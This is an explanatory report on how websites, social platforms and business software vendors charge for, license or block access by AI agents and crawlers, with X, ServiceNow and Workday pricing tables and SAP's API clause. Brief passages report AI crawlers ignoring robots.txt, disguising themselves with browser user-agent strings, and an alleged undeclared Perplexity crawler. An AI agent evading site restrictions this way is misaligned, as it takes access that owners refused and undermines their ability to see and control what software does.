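# How platform owners price and restrict access by AI agents

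## What does an AI agent need from a website, and who can refuse it?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task for a user in several steps, such as searching, booking or buying. Almost all of these tasks require using a system that someone else controls, such as a hotel's website, an airline's app or a company's sales database. The companies that control these systems, called platform owners, can set the terms on which software may use them. For most of the web's history, those terms were loose. Since 2023, and at a faster pace in 2025 and 2026, platform owners have begun to charge AI companies for access, license it by contract, or refuse it. Their choices affect who can build a capable agent, whether the largest AI companies gain an advantage, and how easily anyone can monitor what agents do.

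### One booking, three ways in

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find and book a hotel in Lisbon for Friday. The agent can do this in three ways, and each gives the hotel company different information.

If the company runs an API (application programming interface, an official channel through which one program requests data or actions from another), the agent sends a structured request with the city, dates and number of guests. The API returns a list of rooms and prices as plain data, and the agent makes the reservation with a further request. Each request normally carries a key that the company issued to the agent's developer, so the company can see whose software is calling, what it asked for and how often. It can then raise the price, cap the volume or cancel the key. But an API exists only where the platform owner has chosen to build one, and it covers only the actions the owner chose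 to include. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published a common format for connecting agents to such channels, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but few sites advertise an MCP connection. According to SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), which a vendor of search-marketing tools compiles largely from Cloudflare's data, a scan of 114,605 leading domains on 26 October found an MCP listing on 0.5% of them.

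Without an API, the agent can still fetch public pages. Its maker's servers request the hotel's web page much as a browser would, and the model reads the text. The hotel's logs show the page requested, an internet address that usually belongs to a data centre, and a user-agent string, the short text with which a browser or bot identifies itself. When ChatGPT fetches a page for a user, that text includes "ChatGPT-User". The log therefore points to the AI company but not to the person who asked. The request also lacks that person's login, so the agent can compare prices and read the cancellation terms but can rarely finish the booking.

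To finish the booking, the agent can operate a browser inside the user's own account, clicking and typing until it reaches the payment page. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, a July 2026 post for Cloudflare's customers, give Google's Gemini or Claude operating the Chrome browser as examples. The hotel company sees a known customer's valid login, quite possibly with an ordinary Chrome user-agent string and a home internet address. It knows whose account is booking the room but may not know that software is operating the browser.

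### Training, search and acting for a user

A program that fetches the hotel's page may be collecting text to train a model, building a search index, or answering one person's question. The three requests can look identical when they arrive, because they differ in what happens to the page afterwards, on someone else's computers.

Even so, platform owners now treat these uses differently. Lee and Becker define training as taking content to train or fine-tune a model, which absorbs it permanently. They define search as building a database of a site in advance to answer later questions, for which the site's owner should expect visitors or some other fair return. An agent is software that acts for a person, usually in real time and often while that person waits. This category is broad enough to include both a chatbot that reads a single page and software that controls a whole browser. Checkout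 has its own label, "Transact", one of eight further categories that range from price scraping to uptime monitoring.

OpenAI and Anthropic make it fairly easy to tell their programs apart by purpose, because each program has its own name. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search and ChatGPT-User for pages a user has asked for. Site owners act on the distinction. Among 4,367 leading domains whose published crawler rules Cloudflare scanned in late October, SEOmator counts 639 that block GPTBot from at least some pages and 363 that expressly allow it. More domains allow OAI-SearchBot (332) than block it (292).

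Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training, which Cloudflare calls a mixed-use crawler. An owner who wants to appear in Google's results has to let Googlebot in, and cannot tell from the visit what else Google will do with the page. In July, Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September 2026 Cloudflare would apply the strictest relevant rule, so any customer who had blocked training would also block Googlebot. Cloudflare changed course before the plan took effect. Its *Have it both ways* (2026) offered a compromise, which Rijo's *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026) describes in detail. Under a new setting, "Disallow AI Training", Cloudflare publishes a no-training request on the site's behalf, blocks training-only crawlers, and still lets the three mixed-use crawlers in. A stricter setting, "Block", keeps those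 three out even for search.

A site owner who wants search traffic still depends on Google, Apple and Microsoft keeping their word, and Microsoft aims to support the new request only from early 2027. According to Rijo, about 17% of sites on Cloudflare block AI training and under 1% block search. Google supplies 91% of the referral visits that Cloudflare counts, which is probably why few owners would have wanted Cloudflare to block Googlebot for them.

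### Who controls the gate

The published rules in that October scan are in robots.txt, a file in which a site states which automated visitors may fetch which pages. It dates from 1994, and its designers had search engines in mind. The site's owner writes it, and the visitor's operator decides whether to obey. In the September post that Rijo quotes, Cloudflare concedes that the file cannot identify a crawler, establish its purpose or stop it. It is hard to measure how many operators disobey, but TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies, found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had put off limits, according to the marketing trade publication PPC Land.

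A robots.txt rule identifies a bot by its user-agent string, which the bot's operator can set to anything. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare: Machine Traffic Could Hit 1,000x Human Traffic In 5 Years*, found that the largest "AI crawler" on one site was a program hunting for login credentials under a nonprofit's name. A crawler can also pass for a person by using a browser's string. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of running an undeclared crawler with a generic browser string alongside its declared one. Small sites have the least protection against either kind of disguise. Cloudflare's free plan identifies AI crawlers by their user-agent strings, which catches the well-known bots that name themselves, but more thorough detection costs money.

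Anti-bot checks test visitors instead of trusting the names they give. The most familiar is the CAPTCHA, the puzzle of distorted letters or traffic lights. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) observes that CAPTCHAs require visitors to be human, which is awkward for software with a legitimate task. Other checks run in the background and score the visitor's internet address, the technical details of its browser or the timing of its clicks. The site's owner installs the checks, usually buying them from a specialist firm. They are the main obstacle for an agent working inside the user's own account, since a browser never consults robots.txt and its user-agent string looks normal. The checks can also mistake an agent for a scraper. *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* (Parvez, 2026), published just after the blocks of October 2026, lists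 such faulty detection as a reason for blocking, alongside security worries and deliberate refusal.

Many owners hand the whole job to a content delivery network, a company that carries traffic between visitors and many sites and can filter it. Requests reach the network before they reach the hotel's own server, so the network can admit a visitor, give it a puzzle to solve, refuse it or quote it a price for the page. Cloudflare matters most here, with more than 20% of web domains behind it. The hotel picks the settings, but Cloudflare defines the categories, chooses the defaults and keeps the list of "Verified" bots. To get on that list, an operator has to represent itself honestly and not abuse the access it receives. Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default.

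That gives a company that owns neither the hotel nor the agent a large say in whether the agent can use the hotel's website. Lee and Becker regard the threat of losing trusted status across so much of the web as a useful deterrent, and it probably is. They also concede that the system may not extend to users who cannot risk being identifiable. An individual running a home-made agent has no reputation for Cloudflare to verify.

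### The older bargain

Website owners used to let search engines copy their pages, without a signed agreement, because the engines sent them readers, who saw advertisements or bought things. According to Cloudflare, owners allowed search crawlers for decades because Googlebot made their sites easier to find and so increased their revenue.

AI weakens the exchange by answering the user's question directly. According to PPC Land, Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, studied 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits where Google showed an AI summary, compared with 15% where it did not. Google called the method flawed. Later studies by search-marketing firms also found large drops in clicks.

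Most of the numbers on what has happened since come from Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking bots and charging them, so it benefits when site owners are worried. But it also sees an unusually large share of the web, and nobody else publishes figures of comparable breadth, so it makes sense to use its figures and check what each one measures.

Machines now make more requests than people do for HTML, the text of web pages, but they still account for a minority of all web traffic. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) put automated visitors at more than half of the traffic reaching its sites at the end of September, with AI agents growing fastest. This holds for HTML requests. Humans made 47% of those on 2 December 2025 and 42.6% in the week to 5 June 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. By October they made 35.0%, if SEOmator's split by type of visitor uses the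 same HTML measure, as the matching Cloudflare chart does. When everything a site serves is counted, including images and scripts, TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) puts bots at only about 35% of traffic in the third quarter.

Most bot requests also have nothing to do with AI. In SEOmator's October breakdown, non-AI bots made 54.6% of requests, AI bots 6.3% and mixed-use crawlers 4.0%.

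*Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that crawling for AI training made up 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025, counting only crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify. PPC Land gave a figure of 50.6% for the week to 5 June and presented it as a share of all automated traffic. That cannot be right, because AI bots and mixed-use crawlers together make up only about a tenth of page requests. The figure is almost certainly a share of AI-bot requests.

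By October that share had fallen to 43.8%, almost the same as in January. But this series includes mixed-use crawlers. Without them, training fell from about 89% of AI crawling in January, which matches the first-quarter figure in Weiss (2026, *Cloudflare Radar Special Report*), to about 72% in October. Most of the lost share went to search crawling. User-requested fetches also grew, from 2.2% to 3.9% of AI-bot requests.

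That last number can be accurate even if traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, a figure Fortune (2026) quotes from HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection. Growth that large usually starts from a tiny base, and Cloudflare's count of declared bots would miss an agent that looks like an ordinary browser.

The crawl-to-refer ratio comes closest to measuring the old bargain, in which websites allowed crawling in return for visitors. It is the number of HTML pages a company's bots fetch divided by the number of visits that come from that company's products. SEOmator took these monthly values from Cloudflare, and October's covers data through the 30th.

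| Pages fetched per visitor sent back | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Mistral | 22 | 29,943 | no visitors counted |
| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Anthropic's ratio of crawls to referrals fell about 99-fold as Claude began sending readers to the sources it cites. Perplexity's rose because its crawling grew much faster than its referrals. OpenAI's October jump is mostly a measurement artefact. Cloudflare identifies referrals by the Referer header, which names the page a click came from, and in October ChatGPT's links largely stopped passing it. On SEOmator's own site, visits from ChatGPT rose 48% between September and October, while the share carrying the header fell from about half to almost nothing. Clicks from Claude's phone app carry no header either. The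 published ratios are therefore upper limits. They also combine a company's training crawler, which sends no visitors to websites, with the bots that might.

AI companies have seen a collapse in the number of visitors they send per page crawled, but, surprisingly, Cloudflare's data do not show one for Google. At 3.8 pages crawled per visitor, Google is about where it was in January 2025. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said in May 2025 that Google's ratio had risen from two to fifteen over a decade. Cloudflare's published series put it at 5.4 that July, and PPC Land notes that the company has never reconciled the two figures. The ratio cannot show whether total visits fell, since crawling and referrals can shrink together. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic to some heavily crawled categories dropped by as much as 40% in under a year.

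For the hotel, the ratio of pages taken to visitors returned is a poor guide. An agent that reads ten pages and then books a room in its user's browser counts as ten pages taken and no visitor returned, yet the hotel has a paying guest. A newspaper funded by advertising earns nothing from the same ten pages. Cloudflare's July defaults for new domains roughly followed this distinction, blocking agents only on pages that carry ads, on the reasoning that the owner meant a person to see them. Bandara and colleagues would go further and give an agent the same access as the person it acts for, as long as it keeps to speed limits and declares whom it represents. But unless someone can verify that declaration, it is no more reliable than a user-agent string.

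## What do social platforms now charge software to read and post?

A platform owner that steers software towards its API can bill the developer for every request. X, formerly Twitter, publishes a price for each post that a program reads or writes. Reddit requires anyone who wants its data through the API to apply first. A developer can therefore estimate an X bill in a few minutes but has to ask Reddit what it will allow and on what terms.

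### How X went from free to metered

Until around 2010, developers could use Twitter's API for free with hardly any restrictions. According to heise's *Usage-based instead of flat rate*, a German news report from February 2026, third-party apps such as Tweetbot helped the network grow. Twitter added usage caps before Elon Musk bought it in 2022, and under Musk it shut out popular apps overnight.

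In February 2023 Twitter (now X) announced the end of free access. It postponed the change several times, then kept a very limited free plan of up to 1,500 posts a month (Onizuka 2026, *Vous voulez publier automatiquement un lien sur X ?*). A Basic plan cost $100 a month, and a $5,000 Pro plan followed a few weeks later. Larger customers negotiated Enterprise contracts, which early reports put at around $42,000 a month. Musk said the charges would end automated spam, but they also hindered accounts that post automatic updates about natural disasters and extreme weather (Gordon 2023, *Reddit will charge companies and organizations to access its data*).

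X later doubled the price of Basic to $200 and raised its monthly reading allowance from 10,000 posts to 15,000, according to TechRadar's *X is ramping up the cost of its basic API tier*. By January 2026, free users could read 100 posts a month and Pro subscribers could read a million. A developer who needed more than Basic and its two permitted top-ups had to move to Pro, which cost 25 times as much.

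X filled that gap with pay-per-use pricing, in which developers buy credits in advance and X deducts a small amount for each item they read or write. X's *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of its developer changelog, dates a closed pilot to October 2025 and the public launch to 6 February 2026. X said it wanted to open its API to independent developers, start-ups and hobbyists. It also launched an MCP connection so AI models could use the API directly.

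X at first let existing subscribers keep Basic or Pro, but has since withdrawn both. According to Ramonov's *X (Twitter) API Pricing* (2026), X announced the end of Basic on 21 May and began moving its subscribers to pay-per-use after 1 June. It announced the end of Pro on 14 August, and each Pro subscription ends on its own cutover date after 1 September. Ramonov sells a tool that posts to X for customers, so she has an interest in making the API look expensive, but she quotes X's announcement directly. A developer signing up in December 2026 can choose pay-per-use or negotiate an Enterprise contract.

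X last changed its main rates on 20 April 2026. X lists them as follows.

| What the software does | Price per item |
|---|---|
| Read someone else's post | $0.005 |
| Read a profile, or one entry in a follower list | $0.010 |
| Read the developer's own posts, followers or bookmarks | $0.001 |
| Publish a post without a link | $0.015 |
| Publish a post with a link | $0.200 |
| Reply when the other user has "summoned" the account | $0.010 |

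These rates appear to have held through the autumn. Xpoz (2026), a company that sells social media data, checked X's documentation on 4 October and found the prices per request unchanged since August. Onizuka reported that the $0.200 link price was still in force on 2 October, and *X API Pay Per Use* (Akdogan, 2026) still used $0.005 per post on 12 November.

X's own pages disagree about the monthly cap because X raised it. In June X limited pay-per-use customers to 2 million post reads a month, and its *Enterprise API pricing and custom plans* repeated that figure in July. By late November the limit was 3 million per billing cycle. Xpoz dates the increase to between August and 4 October. The current cap is therefore 3 million, and a developer who needs more has to negotiate an Enterprise contract.

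### The bill for an agent that answers questions

An agent might answer 100 questions a day about what people on X think of a product, hotel or news event. For each question, it might read 50 posts and look up 20 of the people who wrote them, perhaps to tell customers from the company's staff.

- Posts: 100 questions × 50 posts × 30 days = 150,000 reads, at $0.005 each, or $750.
- Profiles: 100 questions × 20 profiles × 30 days = 60,000 reads, at $0.010 each, or $600.

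The total is $1,350 a month, or 45 cents a question. The agent reads far fewer profiles than posts, but each profile costs twice as much, so profiles account for almost half the total. A developer who doesn't need author details would save $600.

The figure is an upper limit for this pattern of use because X charges a developer only once for an item read several times in the same UTC day. If all 100 questions concerned the same football match and drew on the same posts and people, the month would cost $13.50. X calls this deduplication a "soft guarantee" and warns that it can fail during outages.

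Pay-per-use costs much less than the fixed plans for software that reads a moderate amount, but no less for software that used a plan's full allowance.

| Monthly use | Old plan | Pay-per-use |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 posts read | $200 (Basic) | $75 |
| The agent above | $5,000 (Pro) | $1,350 |
| 1 million posts read | $5,000 (Pro) | $5,000 |
| 1 million posts read, 300,000 published without links | $5,000 (Pro) | $9,500 |
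| 3 million posts read | Enterprise | $15,000 |

Ramonov's $9,500 figure is for a customer who used all of Pro's allowance. The question-answering agent gains the most because its 150,000 posts far exceeded Basic's limit but were a small fraction of Pro's.

When pay-per-use launched, heise objected that moderate use would quickly bring costs back to the old level. That objection is weak for reading posts, because the $200 that once bought 15,000 reads now buys 40,000. It is stronger for publishing, because Basic allowed an app up to 50,000 posts a month, which would now cost $750 even without links.

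Developers' bills are also no longer predictable, which matters more for agents than for ordinary software. A scheduled program makes the same requests every day, but an agent decides how much to read, so a vague question can cost several times as much as a precise one. X lets developers set a spending limit, but according to Ramonov, former Pro subscribers' accounts are set by default to buy another $5,000 of credit whenever the balance falls below $250, up to $10,000 per billing cycle.

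Costs become a serious problem once the agent has customers. A customer who asks ten questions a day would cost the developer $135 a month in X fees, more than most people would pay for the service. At 50 posts a question, the cap of 3 million posts a month limits the agent to 2,000 questions a day, which would cost $27,000 a month. Beyond that, the developer needs an Enterprise contract.

Developers may need an Enterprise contract well before they reach the reading limit, because X also restricts what pay-per-use customers may build. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) examines X's Developer Terms for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in such documents. The terms reserve self-service access for hobbyists, prototypes, early-stage integrations and apps with a limited number of users. Other commercial uses still require Enterprise.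 So the published rates are probably the price of building and testing an agent on X, or of running a small one.

X's Enterprise prices are private, but resale prices give some indication of them. Circleboom holds an Enterprise agreement and resells X posts. Akdogan, who writes for the company, reports that $100 buys between 22,000 and 28,500 posts there, compared with 20,000 from X directly. Circleboom could be selling at a loss to attract customers, but it more likely pays a lower wholesale price. If so, large buyers pay less per post than small ones.

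### Reading a user's own account

The $0.001 rate seems intended for personal agents. A user might ask such an agent which of their posts did best last month or who has started following them, and X says the rate makes these apps "significantly cheaper" to build. But the rate applies only when the person whose data the software reads also owns the developer app making the request. A company that builds one agent for thousands of customers owns the app itself, so it pays the ordinary rates even when a customer asks about their own account. Reading a customer's list of 5,000 followers would cost the company $50, while a customer with their own developer app would pay $5.

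An agent's maker could avoid this by having each customer register as an X developer, but few ordinary users would bother. X's owner sells its own agent, Grok Bot, whose connection to X launched on 29 August and sets up a developer account for the user, according to Ramonov. That seems to qualify the user for the lower rate, though X's pricing page does not mention Grok Bot. Paying users also receive free X API credits, which Hutchinson (2026), in *X offers free API credits for its Grok Bot*, describes as a way to try the tool on their own account's performance.

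### A rebate that only one AI company honours

X also returns part of what developers spend as credit with xAI, the AI company under the same ownership that makes the Grok models. xAI has changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, and is now SpaceX's AI unit, according to Smith (2026) in *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X*, though X's developer pages still use the old name. The two businesses now also sell to consumers together, through a plan that combines Grok, Grok Bot, the code editor Cursor and X's premium accounts from $8 a month (SpaceXSI, *Introducing The X Subscription*, 2026).

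X's rebate depends on how much a developer spends in a billing cycle. It is zero below $200, 10% from $200, 15% from $500, and 20% from $1,000. Each rate applies to everything spent so far in the cycle, so crossing a threshold also raises the rebate on earlier purchases. In X's example, a developer who has spent $750 and buys another $250 of credit receives $87.50 for that purchase, because the 20% rate now applies to the full $1,000.

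The question-answering agent would earn $270 a month in credit. SpaceXAI's *Pricing* lists Grok 4.7 at $2 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), so $270 would pay for 135 million tokens, or 45,000 for each question. Fifty short posts and twenty profiles probably come to under 10,000 tokens. Unless the agent rereads its material many times, the rebate would cover the whole model bill of a developer who uses Grok, which X's sister company makes. A developer who prefers Claude or GPT pays X the same price for data and can still collect the credit, but has to find some other use for it.

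SpaceXAI's X Search tool, which lets a Grok model search X, costs $5 per 1,000 posts and $10 per 1,000 profiles, the same as the X API's list prices. X can therefore say that it charges developers on Grok the same price for data as everyone else. But any fee that Grok's owner pays X stays within the same group, so the list price is a real expense only for rivals.

### What X charges for links, and what it no longer sells

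In April 2026 X raised the price of publishing a link through the API from $0.01 to $0.20, and the price of a plain post from $0.01 to $0.015. According to OpenTweet, which sells posting tools, X gave spam as the reason, since spammers usually want people to click on something.

The increase also affects accounts that exist to share links. A news site that posts 20 articles a day used to pay $6 a month and now pays $120. Techmeme, a technology news aggregator with a well-known automated account, replaced its links with text telling readers to visit its site. *X makes it 1,900 percent more expensive to post links*, a news report from that week, predicted that publishers would find X even less attractive, because many people suspect that X already shows posts with links to fewer people.

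OpenTweet objects that a flat fee charges a spammer the same as a bot announcing software updates. That is true, but a fee can still deter spam if spammers earn less per post than legitimate publishers do. X has released no figures on whether spam fell. It charges agents 13 times the plain rate to post a link for a user, whatever the link leads to.

X does not sell some actions on its self-service plans. On 23 February 2026 it stopped pay-per-use software from replying to a post unless the post's author had mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts. X presented this as a response to spam written by language models. On 20 April it removed following, liking and quoting other people's posts from every self-service plan. An agent on these plans can still publish posts for its user, but it cannot reply to a stranger who has not mentioned or quoted the user's account, even if the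 user approves the reply.

X exempted Enterprise customers from the reply rule. This may be reasonable, since X knows who these customers are and can cancel a valuable contract if they misbehave. But it also means that whether software may join a conversation depends on what its developer can afford. An individual's agent that sends one careful reply a week could still fall under the ban.

Ramonov checked 17 scheduling services and reports that only one, Hypefury, has dropped X, which it did in 2026. In October 2024 Hypefury's co-founder, Yannick Veys, had said that X would start charging $1 a month for each connected account, and that Hypefury had more than 120,000 of them. That would come to over $120,000 a month. Hypefury has never explained why it left, so the link to price is a guess.

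In February heise found that three of X's rivals, Threads (Meta's text network), Mastodon and Bluesky, charged nothing for the same kind of access. Threads limited its API to analysis and posting tools, while Mastodon gave developers full freedom. Mastodon and Bluesky are much smaller than X, so they are less useful to an agent.

### Reddit asks who you are first

Reddit announced its own paid API in April 2023, two months after Twitter. It described the API as a "premium access point" for customers who needed more data or broader rights to use it, and set a start date of 19 June but gave no prices. Reddit said it wanted a more sustainable system around its data. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, was blunter in an interview with the *New York Times*. He argued that Reddit's conversations were especially valuable for training chatbots because people write things there that they would otherwise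 say only in therapy, or not at all. He said Reddit did not need to give that value "to some of the largest companies in the world for free". Google and OpenAI had both said that they trained models on Reddit data, and have since signed licensing deals with the company.

The developers who objected were mostly makers of apps for reading Reddit, not AI companies. After calls with Reddit's staff, one of them expected free access for such apps to end. The developer said the staff justified the change by citing server costs and "the opportunity costs of users not using the official app". Neither reason has much to do with AI training. Reddit sells advertising, so it had reason to want people in its own app, and the concern about AI companies came at a convenient time for it. Huffman promised that access would stay free for researchers and for developers who improved the site, for example with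 moderation tools.

Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* now requires anyone who wants Reddit data through the API to request access and get explicit approval first. Applicants may not disguise their purpose or submit several requests for the same purpose. Reddit directs non-commercial developers to Devvit, its own platform for building apps, and asks them to file a ticket if Devvit does not support their idea.

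Reddit requires commercial developers to get written approval, and it replies if the proposal "fits our criteria". The policy doesn't give the criteria or a price. Training AI models on Reddit data also requires written approval, even for non-commercial projects. The developer of the question-answering agent, which would cost $1,350 a month on X, cannot tell from the published rules what Reddit would charge or whether it would approve the agent.

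Once approved, an agent still has to follow Reddit's rules for automated accounts. Its developer has to register it so that it carries a visible "App" label and restrict it to the communities and actions it needs. The agent may send private messages only with the recipient's explicit consent. It may not manipulate votes or post near-identical text in several communities.

Reddit's rule against mixed-use accounts probably matters most for personal agents. Reddit wants app accounts used only to run the app, so a person who lets an agent comment from their ordinary account would appear to break the policy, even if the comments are good. The agent would need a separate, labelled account, which makes it easier for other users to see that they are talking to software but prevents the agent from using its owner's history or standing in a community. To enforce the rule, Reddit can revoke the app's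 access and suspend the accounts, domains or communities connected with it. X, by contrast, allows an agent to publish from its user's account but charges for each post.

Reddit still gives data access to academics at accredited universities and participants in its Reddit for Researchers programme, but only for non-commercial work. They may not keep copies of the data longer than the project strictly needs, and must rerun their queries on the latest export to remove posts that users have since deleted. This protects those users, but it makes published findings hard to check, because a second team would be working from different data.

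Reddit also forbids inferring sensitive characteristics such as health, political affiliation or sexual orientation from its data, or matching users with information from elsewhere. The ban on inference would probably cover a study that classified individual forum members as showing signs of depression, even if the researchers published only totals.

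## How do business software companies charge for or bar outside agents?

Unlike most posts that an agent reads on X or Reddit, which strangers wrote, the invoices, payslips and support tickets in a company's business software are its own records, entered by its staff. But the company usually keeps them in a system that another firm supplies. SAP handles accounts and purchase orders, Salesforce sales records, Workday payroll and staff files, and ServiceNow employees' IT requests. A customer that picks Claude to check its invoices can give Claude permission to see them, but the software vendor's terms govern how Claude may connect.

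Ordinary programs have used business software vendors' APIs for years, for instance to send payroll data to a bank. Vendors now write separate rules for AI agents. SAP forbids outside agents unless they connect through a route it approves, while ServiceNow and Workday allow them and meter their usage.

### SAP's clause

SAP's API policy, published on 27 April 2026, prohibits connecting SAP's APIs to generative or partly autonomous AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls" (SAP, 2026, clause 2.2.2). The clause exempts "SAP-endorsed architectures" and other routes that SAP has set aside for the purpose. Outside those routes, it also forbids large-scale copying of data.

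The word "or" makes the clause broad. It covers an AI system that looks up an order and then checks the stock for it, because the system has executed a sequence of calls. It doesn't cover a conventional script that makes the same two calls every night, because the script isn't an AI system. CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI* separates such "attached" AI systems from "detached" AI, which helps people write code or search documentation without touching live transactions. The clause does not affect detached AI.

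SAP also forbids customers to bypass its controls with proxies, custom code or impersonation, and it may throttle, suspend or end the access of customers who try. It exempts data exports that the law requires, such as when a customer changes supplier. These exports are of little use to an agent, which could read last month's invoices in one but couldn't approve them.

SAP did not publish a list of approved routes with the clause. In May its chief customer officer, Thomas Saueressig, told Techzine (2026) that an outside agent could get access only by handing its task to Joule, SAP's own AI assistant. The handover uses Agent2Agent (A2A), an open format for delegating work between agents. By 30 June SAP was describing more options, according to ASUG's *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), a summary of a webinar for SAP's American user group. Customers can use SAP's new MCP Gateway, which turns their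 existing APIs into tools for any agent and gives each agent its own limited credentials. They can also run other vendors' MCP servers, but at "their own risk".

So an agent built on Claude can now reach SAP records, but only through an intermediary. The MCP Gateway comes only with the two higher editions of SAP's integration software. By the time of the webinar, about 20 customers had tested it and none had gone live on the released version. The gateway for A2A, which SAP prefers, had not shipped by July. *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI* (Tredger, 2026) reports that by late October SAP's chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, was promising "full interoperability" through that gateway. SAP has not rewritten the clause, and the policy it posts as current is still the April version.

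SAP has so far technically blocked only one interface, ODP-RFC, which customers used to copy data out in bulk. It did this with a security patch released on 9 June. Affected customers can postpone the block until 31 December 2026, and SAP still lets them extract the same data through another interface. In its webinar slides, SAP (2026) promised to talk to customers before restricting existing integrations that use its APIs as documented, and not to block or penalize them automatically.

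One webinar participant pointed out that SAP's policy is much stricter than the FAQ SAP wrote to explain it. SAP replied that the policy sets the legal framework and the FAQ covers daily practice. Customers still have reason to worry about the policy, since SAP can rewrite the FAQ whenever it likes. SAPinsider, reporting a consultancy's analysis, expects SAP to enforce the rules when contracts come up for renewal.

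Nobody outside SAP knows what the approved routes will eventually cost. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) warns of a "2027 pricing cliff" that SAP has yet to discuss. DSAG, the German-speaking user group, fears creeping commercialization and wants transparent fair-use rules, according to E3 Magazine. That fear has some basis, since SAP already charges when other vendors' systems create documents in its software. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, told investors that customers would not pay to access their own data, but that promise would not prevent SAP from charging for the gateway.

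### ServiceNow sells actions

ServiceNow opened its system to any outside agent on 5 May 2026 through a product called Action Fabric. For example, an employee can ask Claude to reset a password, and Claude starts the procedure that the company already runs in ServiceNow. Outside agents' actions use up "Assists", the credits that customers already spend on ServiceNow's own AI (Panchbhai, 2026, *ServiceNow opens its full system of action to every AI Agent*). Subscriptions include a set number of Assists, and customers can buy more, according to *ServiceNow’s AI control tower offers hazy view of spend* (2026).

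A January 2026 price list from ServiceNow (2026) on the UK government's procurement marketplace lists 500,000 assists a year for £10,555.31 a month, or about 25 pence each. For the United States, Redress Compliance, a firm that advises software buyers, gives a standard rate of $0.20 per assist and reports negotiated rates between $0.02 and $0.10. It says one agent run uses 25, 50 or 150 assists, depending on how many tools the agent uses.

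| Assists in one run | At $0.20 each | At $0.10 | At $0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $5.00 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| 50 | $10.00 | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| 150 | $30.00 | $15.00 | $3.00 |

An outside agent that does its own reasoning and asks ServiceNow for a single action may use fewer assists than this. Negotiating a price per assist doesn't fix the cost of an action, because under the terms in the UK list, ServiceNow may change how many assists each action uses, and it treats continued use as agreement.

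Snyder, a ServiceNow employee, acknowledges that customers can build their own MCP server on ServiceNow's ordinary API, which presumably avoids the charge. They then have to control which agent can use which tool, filter out personal data and cut off a compromised agent themselves. For the fee, ServiceNow's version lets an administrator approve each agent and pause it instantly. Even so, the JPMorgan analyst Mark Murphy called the fee effectively a tax on customers who use outside agents with data they already store in ServiceNow, according to PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play* (2026).

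### Workday counts requests

Workday charges for outside agents' API requests beyond a free allowance. According to Redress Compliance's *Workday Flex Credits and the Platform Entitlement Clock* (2026), the basic allowance runs from 2.5 million requests a year for customers with fewer than 3,500 employees to 6.5 million for those with 100,000 or more. Beyond that, Workday deducts 60 Flex Credits, its prepaid units, for every 10,000 requests. Requests from Workday's own agents do not count towards the allowance, but those agents use credits for each task, from 1 for a simple self-service action to 750 for searching existing candidates to fill a vacancy.

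Workday has not published a price per credit. Redress Compliance reports estimates from under one cent to ten cents, so 10,000 requests beyond the allowance would probably cost between $0.60 and $6. By comparison, reading 10,000 posts on X costs $50. An agent that made 5,000 Workday requests a day, or about 1.8 million a year, would cost at most about $1,100 a year, even if other software had already used up the allowance.

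Redress Compliance's example also suggests that Workday would charge little for outside agents and get most of its new income from its own agents. In the example, a customer with 45,000 employees makes 20 million requests but has an allowance of 6 million, and the excess uses 84,000 credits. Workday's own agents use another 3.17 million credits. The customer also gets 120,000 free credits a year, which would cover the entire excess if it used none of Workday's agents.

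Workday already counts requests but has suspended charges for extra ones from 30 May 2026 until 31 January 2027. Its *About Platform Consumption Console* (2026) also states that it charges only customers who have signed its new credits policy, which Redress Compliance describes as mandatory at renewal. Redress Compliance warns that a customer who runs out of credits must buy more or stop, whereas Workday promises that its account teams will settle the excess without shutting off service.

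### Why vendors are moving away from the seat

Business software companies have mostly charged per seat, meaning per human user, for about two decades. That worked because a customer with more staff needed more seats. An agent can make thousands of API calls a day without adding a seat. If it does the work of several employees, the customer can cancel those employees' seats.

On ServiceNow's UK price list, the cheapest seat for an IT technician costs £84.44 a month. Suppose a company with 100 technicians gives half of their work to agents and cancels 50 seats. ServiceNow would lose £4,222 a month. At 25 pence per assist and 25 assists per run, it would recover that from about 667 agent runs, or 13 for each cancelled seat. Most technicians surely handle more than 13 requests a month, so at list price ServiceNow would earn much more from the agents than it lost on the seats. With a 90% discount,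 the gap between the highest and lowest US rates above, it would need 133 runs per seat, or about six per working day, so its agent income would be much closer to the income it lost.

Vendors are fairly open about wanting revenue from agents. Workday's chief executive, Aneel Bhusri, has said that charging for agent access offers considerable financial upside, according to PYMNTS. Panchbhai cites a forecast that active AI agents will grow from 28.6 million in 2025 to over 2.2 billion in 2030, and describes each agent as a channel into ServiceNow. Other vendors are also adding usage charges. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, set 3 December 2026 as the date it starts billing for AI use and automated steps beyond an allowance.

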